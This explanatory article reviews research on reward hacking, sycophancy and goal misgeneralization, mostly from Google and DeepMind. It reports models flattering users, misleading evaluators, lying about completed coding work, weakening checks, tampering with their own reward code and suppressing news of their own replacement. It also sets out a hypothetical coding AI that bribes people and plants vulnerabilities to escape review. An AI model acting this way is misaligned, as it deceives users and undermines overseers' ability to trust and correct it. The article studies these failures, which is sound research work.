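# Google and DeepMind researchers on sycophancy and goal misgeneralization

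## How training on human ratings can reward the wrong behaviour

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgments. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. AI safety researchers have long asked whether a model trained to earn good ratings learns to serve people or to win their approval. For most questions the same answer does both, but a false or unhelpful answer can win approval when people have no way of telling that it is false or unhelpful.

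Researchers at Google have written about several aspects of this problem. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had a safety group that studied how trained systems come to do things their designers never wanted. Google Brain, a separate research group, did much of the company's work on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Google merged the two into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Two of the main papers on the problem predate the merger. Work on sycophancy, in which a model tailors its answer to the user's stated view even when that view is wrong, followed a few months later.

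The papers come from different teams, present no shared position and do not all describe the same failure. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe systems that learn a wrong goal even though the feedback was correct. The older and simpler worry is that the feedback itself rewards the wrong behaviour.

### From ratings to rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more frequent. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, presents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the solution. In RLHF, people compare outputs, and the system learns the reward from their comparisons.

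First, a language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and paid human raters say which is better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher than B, about 88% of raters should prefer A. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with higher scores.

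Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its earlier version. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains this penalty by noting that only a tiny fraction of possible strings of words mean anything to people, so a model trained too hard against the reward model can end up producing nonsense that still scores highly.

In the last stage of training, the reward model usually scores answers in place of the human raters. The only check on whether an answer is good is what raters thought of similar answers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says the method therefore depends on two assumptions, that raters recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Google's statement that it used this method, RLHF, to improve Bard, its 2023 chatbot.

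Before training a model on human ratings, developers often apply instruction tuning, in which they collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. No rater scores the model's own answers, so there is no score for training to raise. The model can still learn flattery if the example responses contain it. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour that no designer or rater had thought of.

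### The flipped block

Nine DeepMind researchers discussed that search in a post titled *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). They use the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call much the same thing "reward hacking". The post defines "specification" broadly to include the reward, the choice of training environment and any extra rewards that designers add to help learning.

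Their main example is a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks is hard, and the arm instead flipped the red block over, which left its bottom face pointing up. According to a public copy of the researchers' list of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the reward only required that face to pass a certain height, so the flip was enough. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to overlook until someone has seen the flip.

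A researcher who wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high rewards should be pleased that the arm found one. The post compares the flip with Move 37, which surprised human experts when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Both solutions were unexpected, but in Go the specification was right, since the designers wanted the program to win. The post puts such solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and notes that there is no objective way to tell them apart.

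Krakovna and colleagues conclude that specifying the reward correctly can matter more as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may never find a way to exploit a flawed reward, so it may end up closer to what the designer meant. A very good one can find an intricate solution far from the intended one, even when the mistake in the reward is slight.

They argue this without an experiment that varies the algorithm while holding the reward fixed. Later work with language models partly supports it. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told models to win against a chess engine. Two models trained to reason at length before acting, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, often hacked the task by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

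Comparisons across many models give mixed results. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) cites two studies in which more capable models generally gamed their tasks more often, though in each study one company's models were an exception. Rogero also cites a third study that found the opposite. Both tendencies may be real, since a more capable model can find more loopholes but can also do more tasks properly, so it has less use for them. Rogero reports that the exploits have also grown more sophisticated, which is closer to what the 2020 post predicted.

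### Learning the reward from people

If designers keep leaving conditions out of the rewards they write by hand, they could learn rewards from human judgments instead, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest. People often find it easier to judge whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it. Anyone who watches the arm flip the block can see that it has not stacked anything, even if they could not have written down the three conditions. A reward learned from such judgments would cover cases the designer never listed.

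They treat this as a partial remedy because a learned reward can be gamed too. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while a human evaluator judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made the evaluator think it was grasping the object. Hovering was much easier than grasping and earned the same approval, so training favoured it.

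The post says that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator", which can suggest that it had some idea of an evaluator and aimed to deceive one. The example requires neither. The behaviour could arise because some of the hand's positions happened to look like grasps, people approved of them, and training then made them more common. The case is good evidence that training on human judgments can produce behaviour that misleads the judges, but it is little evidence about whether the resulting system wants approval in any sense.

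Krakovna and colleagues distinguish mistaken human feedback, as in the hand example, from errors in the reward model, which may, for example, generalize badly from the judgments it learned from. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists several such errors from Atari games. In *Hero*, the reward model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to shooting a spider but barely missed, and in *Private Eye* it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect. A person looking closely would not have made these mistakes.

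The two errors need different fixes. As the post points out, more feedback can correct a reward model that generalizes badly, because people can see the new behaviour and rate it poorly. But raters watching through the same camera would have kept mistaking hovering for a good grasp. They needed a better view, and Google DeepMind's later proposals for using AI to help raters respond to that need.

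Both errors have counterparts in language models. OpenAI's models developed a fixation on goblins and gremlins in 2026. Rogero relays the company's explanation that a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored answers mentioning such creatures above similar answers that did not. A few readers would have noticed the goblins quickly, but mistaken feedback is harder to notice. *Deep Learning for Physicists* warns that raters may score a wrong answer highly because it looks convincing, and score a correct one poorly because they cannot follow it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports from daily use that models similarly seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, most of all when the work is hard to check. This is one author's impression, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if the hovering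 hand had an equivalent in text.

The post's last example doesn't depend on human error. In the real world, a system's actions may affect its own specification, which has to exist somewhere, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head. Designers commonly assume that this can't happen, which is true in a sealed simulator. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that manages traffic and earns its reward by satisfying users' preferences. It can give useful directions, or it can nudge users to choose destinations that are easier to reach, which makes their preferences easier to satisfy. Both earn high reward, and the researchers see no clear distinction between them. They call the general problem reward tampering, and mention as an extreme form a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward.

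Better-informed raters would not obviously help here, since the users really are satisfied and would truthfully say so. The problem is how they came to want what they got. But the example is hypothetical, and it fits ordinary RLHF only loosely. Paid raters compare finished answers and move on, so a model has little opportunity to change their tastes. The example fits a product that keeps learning from its regular users' ratings much better.

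### How often it happens

These examples show that gaming is possible, but not how common it is. Krakovna and colleagues had around 60 cases in 2020, drawn from older lists and from contributions by other researchers. A case gets onto such a list when somebody notices odd behaviour and reports it, so the list leaves out runs that went as intended, such as those in which the arm stacked the block.

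Few of the listed cases involve human feedback, which is a further difficulty. The copy of the list in *Specification Gaming Examples*, whose newest entry dates from 2021, contains 62 cases, most of them from games, physics simulators and evolutionary algorithms. Six involve rewards learned from human feedback: the hand, four Atari games, and the only language model on the list. That model produced obscene text because a programming error had reversed the sign of its reward, which had nothing to do with what raters liked. The hand is the only entry that describes a human evaluator being misled.

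Krakovna still rates the evidence as strong. Giving her personal view in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she cites more than 70 examples and similar behaviour in human institutions. She cautions that with language models it can be a judgment call whether a model has gamed the task or simply failed at it. For example, a chatbot that gives a wrong but pleasing answer may not have known the right one.

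Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, went some way towards answering both points. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, and counted how often it did. Two of the settings come close to approval-seeking:

- A customer service agent has to share a link at the end of each conversation so that the customer can rate it. Some customers are friendly and satisfied, others belligerent and dissatisfied. The researchers measured how much more often the model left out the link with the dissatisfied ones.
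- An email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message recommends a replacement, in some runs for the email assistant itself and in others for the user's Slack assistant. The measure is how much more often the model told the user to ignore the message when its own replacement was at stake.

Comparing the two groups within each setting addresses Krakovna's reservation quite well. A model that shares the link with happy customers can share links, so inability is unlikely to explain a gap between the groups.

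Every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The researchers also compared four pairs of models in which the second was the first with further reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed more than the first, by 32% to 170%. Explicitly telling models not to exploit the setting reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

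All four pairs trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and only some also trained against reward models. The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general tendency to exploit whatever scores the output, but it doesn't show how much human raters contribute to that tendency.

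The rates also don't carry over directly to ordinary use, because the researchers put a loophole in every setting and measured how often models took it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another, so any single figure for how often models exploit loopholes is doubtful. Evidence from real work is only starting to appear. Rogero cites an August 2026 study by the research group Transluce, which searched transcripts of people's coding sessions for models that lied about having completed a task or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and classed nearly 2% as flagrant or highly consequential.

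## Sycophancy and the attempt to train it away

Sycophancy is one of the most widely documented ways language models please people at the expense of the truth. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured it in Google's models and then tried to remove it by further training.

The researchers worked with PaLM, a family of models that Google had trained to predict text, and Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. The models had 8 billion, 62 billion or 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google had trained one of the two 62-billion-parameter models for longer than the other.

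### Opinions and false sums

The first three tests used questions of opinion, with no correct answer, about language research, philosophy and politics. In each prompt, a user introduced themselves, revealed a view and asked the model to choose an answer. Wei and colleagues took the questions from earlier work at Anthropic and counted how often the model's choice matched the user's view in 1,000 examples on each topic. When the prompt left out the user's view, the models did not favour the answers that would have matched it, so the matches came from what the user had said.

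Larger models matched the user's opinion more often. The rate rose by 19.8% from PaLM-8B to PaLM-62B and by another 10.0% from PaLM-62B to PaLM-540B. Instruction tuning raised it for every model, by an average of 26.0% for the 8B model. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the underlying measure is a percentage of answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the instruction data may contain nothing that distinguishes opinions from instructions, so a model learns to treat a user's opinion much like an instruction to express that opinion.

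They found the effect of size more puzzling. In a footnote, they suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. If so, a small model could have the same tendency to agree but score lower because it often picks the wrong option. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents much the same explanation as established fact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, more cautiously notes that trends with size depend on the setting and may be confounded by differences in model family, preference data and test design.

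Opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to abandon, so Wei and colleagues also wrote 2,500 false sums. The user asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a claim such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All the Flan-PaLM models except the smallest rejected these claims close to 100% of the time. When the user introduced himself as a professor of mathematics and said he agreed with the claim, all the models tended to switch and agree with him.

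The researchers conclude that the models know the sum is wrong but agree with it anyway. Their evidence is that the same model rejects the sum when nobody endorses it, which shows knowledge in a reasonable but limited sense. The prompt gives the user a relevant profession as well as an opinion. No qualification makes this sum plausible, though deferring to a mathematician might be sensible on a hard question.

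### Teaching models to ignore the user's opinion

To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues trained the models on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. They built the claims from 17 public datasets of labelled text. If a dataset labelled "this movie is great" as positive, they could write a true claim, that the phrase is positive sentiment, or a false one, that it is not. They then added an invented user, with a name, an age and a doctorate in linguistics, who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct answer depended only on the label, so a model could not reliably get it by copying the user.

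This works only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. If it can't, the right answers look random, and it may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The researchers therefore took 100,000 examples, removed the opinions and asked each model about the claims alone. They dropped the examples each model got wrong, so each model had its own training set. They then mixed the new examples with the original instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained each model for 1,000 steps. This took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

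After the training to reduce sycophancy, every model matched the user's view less often on the opinion questions. The reductions ranged from 4.7% for Flan-PaLM-62B to 10.0% for the longer-trained model of the same size. The 8B model's rate fell by 8.8%, about a third of the increase from instruction tuning.

On the sums, the larger models now scored close to perfectly whether or not the professor endorsed the claim, although the new training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model instead agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had been guessing all along and that the filter therefore kept claims it had got right by luck. Filtering clearly mattered for Flan-PaLM-62B, which behaved erratically when the researchers left in the claims it had misjudged and scored almost perfectly when they removed them all.

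However, every test sum was false, so a model that had learned always to disagree would also get a perfect score. The smallest model's behaviour shows that this training can leave a model giving the same answer to every sum. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test correct sums. In preliminary attempts, the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even without a user's opinion, perhaps because it is easier to see that 49 + 48 is not two million than that it is 97.

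The training data contained both true and false claims, so a model that always disagreed would have done badly in training. But a model could learn to judge film reviews correctly and still reject every sum it was given. The opinion questions are better evidence of a general change, because neither always agreeing nor always disagreeing is right, but the improvement on them was modest.

### Sycophancy without raters

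Wei and colleagues call sycophancy a basic form of reward hacking, in which a model gives the user's preferred answer "in order to look favorable". Their own experiments don't fit this description well, because neither PaLM nor Flan-PaLM had gone through RLHF, so there was no rater's reward to hack. Sycophancy still grew with model size, even before instruction tuning. PaLM's training text may be a source, since people who announce a view often do so among others who share it.

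According to another footnote, ChatGPT and Google's Bard did not show significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments, possibly because of extra training data or hidden instructions placed before the conversation. Bard had gone through RLHF, yet it seems to have done better on this test than models trained without human ratings. This is weak evidence that ratings don't increase sycophancy, because the footnote gives no figures and the extra data or instructions could have masked the ratings' effect. The footnote does show that results from PaLM can't be assumed to hold for a finished chatbot.

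### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested five finished chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback, on more natural requests and found plenty of sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Meta's LLaMA 2 was affected most.

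To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6%. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

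A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The researchers used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score answers that convincingly supported each misconception and answers that corrected it. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but the comparison was uneven. The sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction was something like "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me". Corrections that explained the error usually outscored the sycophantic answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

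Two kinds of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating the user's mistakes, increased during reinforcement learning on Claude 2. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, both repeating mistakes and giving in to a suggested answer became less common. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which fits what Wei and colleagues saw in PaLM. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, and this one did not.

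### When ratings make it worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that helps explain these mixed results. In the idealised form of RLHF they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Agreement rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1, and to 88% with β = 2. If corrections score one point more instead, agreement falls to 27% with β = 1.

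So RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of answer the reward model favours. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims before RLHF. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just under 3% in the first case, because there is so little agreement to amplify. Earlier stages of training therefore have a large effect on the outcome, even if the amplification comes from ratings.

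Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user held a mistaken view, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned counterpart. The paper's title is broader than its theory, in which amplification depends on a bias in the ratings.

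*Epistemic Traps* (2026), another theoretical paper, derives sycophancy from the assumption that feedback favours agreeing answers over honest ones. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked this assumption at Meta with three collections of human judgments, including the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. The preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

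Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. Raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims by 14.5% in the Anthropic data and 14.2% in Chatbot Arena, a preference that should not be trained away. But on invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4%, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach flattery because they generally like agreement. They also note that a model might learn from the valid claims to agree in general. They did not train any models on these ratings, so how far this happens is still unknown.

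The bias can also arise without human ratings. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge instead of human raters. They had another model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training on criteria that emphasised such values produced inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for criteria that favoured the opposite. The researchers chose 20 values because they were likely to show the effect, so the experiment shows how the bias can arise but not how large it usually is.

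The best-known failure in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the company had given too much weight to short-term signals of what people preferred. If that explanation is right, the episode shows that approval can be a poor guide to quality more directly than anything in the PaLM experiments.

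### Sycophancy as misalignment

Google DeepMind treats sycophancy as a form of misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing severe harm from AI that can match people across most mental tasks. The plan defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. It uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model that does not mean to flatter. The harmful output only needs an intrinsic reason, which is a cause that lies in the model or its training and that the model could in principle predict, even if it could not put the reason into words. If a model jokes about death to someone who happens to be at a funeral, the plan counts the joke as a mistake because its cause is extrinsic, since nobody told the model where the user was.

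The plan gives two possible intrinsic reasons for sycophancy. Raters may have given better feedback to answers that matched their own views, or some part of the model may infer how the user feels about a question, and this may influence the model's evaluation without any check on whether the argument is correct. Both can be true, since biased feedback could have produced or strengthened such a part. Only the second reason could apply to PaLM, because there were no raters.

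The first reason is also incomplete. A paid rater and a user are usually different people, so rewarding a model for agreeing with the rater doesn't necessarily teach it to agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because the rater then shares the user's misconceptions.

As an illustration, the plan reports a model whose evaluation of an argument agreed with the user's view 80% of the time, and takes its example dialogue from Sharma and colleagues. They measured how often feedback became more positive than it had been without a stated preference. Feedback can become more positive and still call an argument weak, so a high score on that measure is not quite the same as agreement.

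The plan lists sycophancy among cases where the model has no long-term goal, which it describes as easier to identify and fix. Elsewhere it describes sycophancy as influence-seeking that human feedback has reinforced. Sharma and colleagues provided evidence that feedback can reward agreement, but they did not show that the models agreed in order to gain influence. A part of the model that tracks the user's sentiment would be enough to explain the behaviour.

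### Training for consistency

Later work at Google DeepMind tries to stop a user's opinion from changing a model's answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe that a model often answers correctly until the user mentions an opinion. They write two versions of each question, one plain and one in which the user favours a wrong answer, and train the model to respond to both the same way.

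They did this with two methods. In the first, the model answers the plain question, and training teaches it to give the same answer when the opinion is present. The second works on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Training makes the activations for the question with the opinion resemble those for the plain question, over the text that both prompts share at the end. The table shows Irpan and colleagues' figures for the percentage of test questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

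| Model | Before | Trained on its answers | Trained on its activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Both methods reduced sycophancy in all the Gemma models, which Google releases for anyone to download and modify. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, was much less sycophantic to begin with and improved less. Its gain from training on activations was within the margin of error.

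The main difference from the 2023 remedy is the source of the training answers. Wei and colleagues used labels from datasets and threw out claims that the model misjudged. Irpan and colleagues use the model's own current answers, so developers don't have to maintain a separate set of good responses that may go out of date. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. But training on the model's own answers can make it consistently wrong, since it learns to give the same answer with or without the user's opinion, whether or not that answer is true.

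As with the false sums, the user in this test always suggests a wrong answer, so a model that learned to avoid whatever the user suggests would do well. Training on activations seems less open to this shortcut because it aims to remove the opinion's effect altogether.

### Newer models and users they know

In its launch post for Gemini 3, quoted in *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026), Google claims the model "shows reduced sycophancy". The quoted sentence includes no figure or explanation of how Google achieved the reduction. Gemini 3 is no longer the newest generation, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 4 Argon, with a card updated in October 2026.

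Independent researchers have tested some of the models in between. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement. They then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, as assistants with a memory often do. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

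The users and profiles were synthetic, so these numbers don't measure how often real users encounter the problem. But the models were the same with and without the profile, so information supplied during use can bring out sycophancy without further training. Consistency training could teach models to ignore the profile too, but assistants keep profiles because some answers, such as a recipe for someone with an allergy, should depend on who is asking.

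## Goal misgeneralization and the possibility of learning to seek approval

If raters reward flattery, better ratings should make the model less flattering. But even correct ratings would not prevent the failure described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), where a system can do everything right in training and still learn a goal that only happened to coincide with what its designers wanted.

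### Two goals with the same score

Training searches for parameter settings that score well, and more than one setting may do so. Suppose two functions, f₁ and f₂, each map what a system observes to what it does. They score equally well in every training situation but produce different actions in some new one. Which one the system learns depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a type of model and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. The danger of unintended behavior is greater under distribution shift, when the system meets situations unlike those it trained on.

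In a well-known example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues studied CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, according to *Institutional AI* (2026), the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. In another of their games, the agent trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were more keys than chests, it collected all the keys, though only half were useful.

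Shah and colleagues call a failure in a new situation goal misgeneralization if the system could pursue the intended goal but instead behaves consistently with some other goal. "Could" means that a little more training or a better prompt would make the system do the intended task well. "Consistently" means that its behaviour amounts to doing a different task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so the CoinRun agent's failure counts even if the agent has only a habit of running right.

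### Following the wrong guide

The paper's main example is an agent that moves around a simulated world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often led the way, sometimes disappearing partway through, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. The agent earned no reward for the following itself, although its training included a separate task of predicting the bot's position.

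The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in an incorrect order. The agent followed this bot too, losing reward, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent that followed the bot could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues don't count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer did anything competently. It also lost fewer points, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero, whereas one that navigates well towards the wrong spheres keeps losing points.

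Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", despite instructions to answer once it knew every value. Its behaviour fits a goal of asking at least one question first, though "goal" is a strong word for a pattern picked up from ten examples.

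Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so these examples are weak evidence of how common it is. But they found the agent that follows the bot "in the wild", in earlier DeepMind work. More varied training also fixed some of the failures. In one game, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters had gone, but an agent trained on 100-step games did not. More variety also fixed the failure in CoinRun, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that a method that favours training situations where the two goals require different actions helps too.

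It is hard to know what to vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and always booked restaurants because the user liked them. It might keep pushing restaurants once the user wanted video calls. To prevent this, its designers would have had to think of including a pandemic in its training.

The 2022 paper also doesn't predict which goal a system will learn. Brown and Young (2026) began to address this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They then fitted a single score to each object, and these scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs not used for fitting. Shape generally influenced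 the agents' choices more than colour. Agents later trained on a second object kept some of their preference for features of the first.

If language models behave similarly, whether they learn to pursue approval could depend on how prominent approval is in training and on what they learned earlier. Maze experiments can't show whether this is true of language models, but they suggest that chance alone doesn't determine which goal a system learns.

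### A failure that is hard to classify

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested targeting less closely watched shelves and switching bar codes. Shah and colleagues speculate that most of its training questions were innocuous, so following the rule "give an informative answer" led to the same ratings as following the rule "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

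But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If they would have preferred the shoplifting tips to a refusal, the model had learned what the ratings rewarded, and the fault lay in the ratings. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had probably disagreed with one another about such answers, so Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The case suggests that failures in commercial models are hard to diagnose, since even the people who trained this one could only guess which answers the raters had favoured.

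### The merge button

Shah and colleagues use a hypothetical coding AI to argue that training on human ratings could produce a dangerous AI that seeks approval. The coding AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Its developers train it by RLHF on programmers' comparisons of pull requests, and people click "merge" to accept the ones that are good enough.

1. The programmers judge correctly, so more useful pull requests get better ratings.
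2. During training, the best way to get people to click "merge" is to write useful code. An AI that aims at merges therefore behaves just like one that aims at useful code, and scores just as well.
3. Training could produce either AI. Suppose it produces the one that aims at merges.
4. The AI has internet access and learns about its own situation, including that people monitor it and would shut it down if it behaved catastrophically.
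5. Once it is capable enough, it finds ways to get more merges without writing useful code, and uses them when it expects nobody to notice.

In the story, the AI hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click the button. Shah and colleagues expect that nothing will happen quite as they describe, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

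The spheres and CoinRun examples support step 3 only as a possibility, and they support step 5 even less. The CoinRun agent kept doing what it had always done, and nobody saw it invent a new way of getting to the right. An AI that switches from programming to bribery has to use its goal to choose between plans it has never tried. The paper's definition doesn't require that ability, so an example can meet the definition without showing it.

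Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* retells the story without assuming that the ratings are correct. This AI is rewarded based on how many of its pull requests people deploy, even those with subtle faults. It writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and learns to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Later, its developers trust it enough to give it more permissions and less oversight, and it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

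The change makes the argument considerably stronger. The two goals earn the same reward if the ratings are correct, but if reviewers miss some faults, an AI that aims at approval can score higher because it is also rewarded for bad code that looks good. Training then favours approval through specification gaming, and goal misgeneralization determines how broad a goal the AI learns. It might learn only to write easy tests, or it might learn to get code deployed by whatever means it has. Both goals fit the training, but only the broader one leads the AI to plant a vulnerability. With better reviewers, aiming at approval would no longer earn more reward, as in the 2022 story.

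The plan cites a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues as an example of the two failures combining. They trained models in settings that offered minor opportunities for gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change their reward function. This is evidence that learning to please people in small ways can generalize to something more serious, though in this experiment it usually did not.

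### Outer and inner misalignment

Many researchers call failures like specification gaming "outer" misalignment and failures like goal misgeneralization "inner" misalignment. Shah and colleagues define outer misalignment as a gap between what the designers want and the scoring function they train with, and inner misalignment as a gap between that scoring function and the goal that best describes the system's behaviour.

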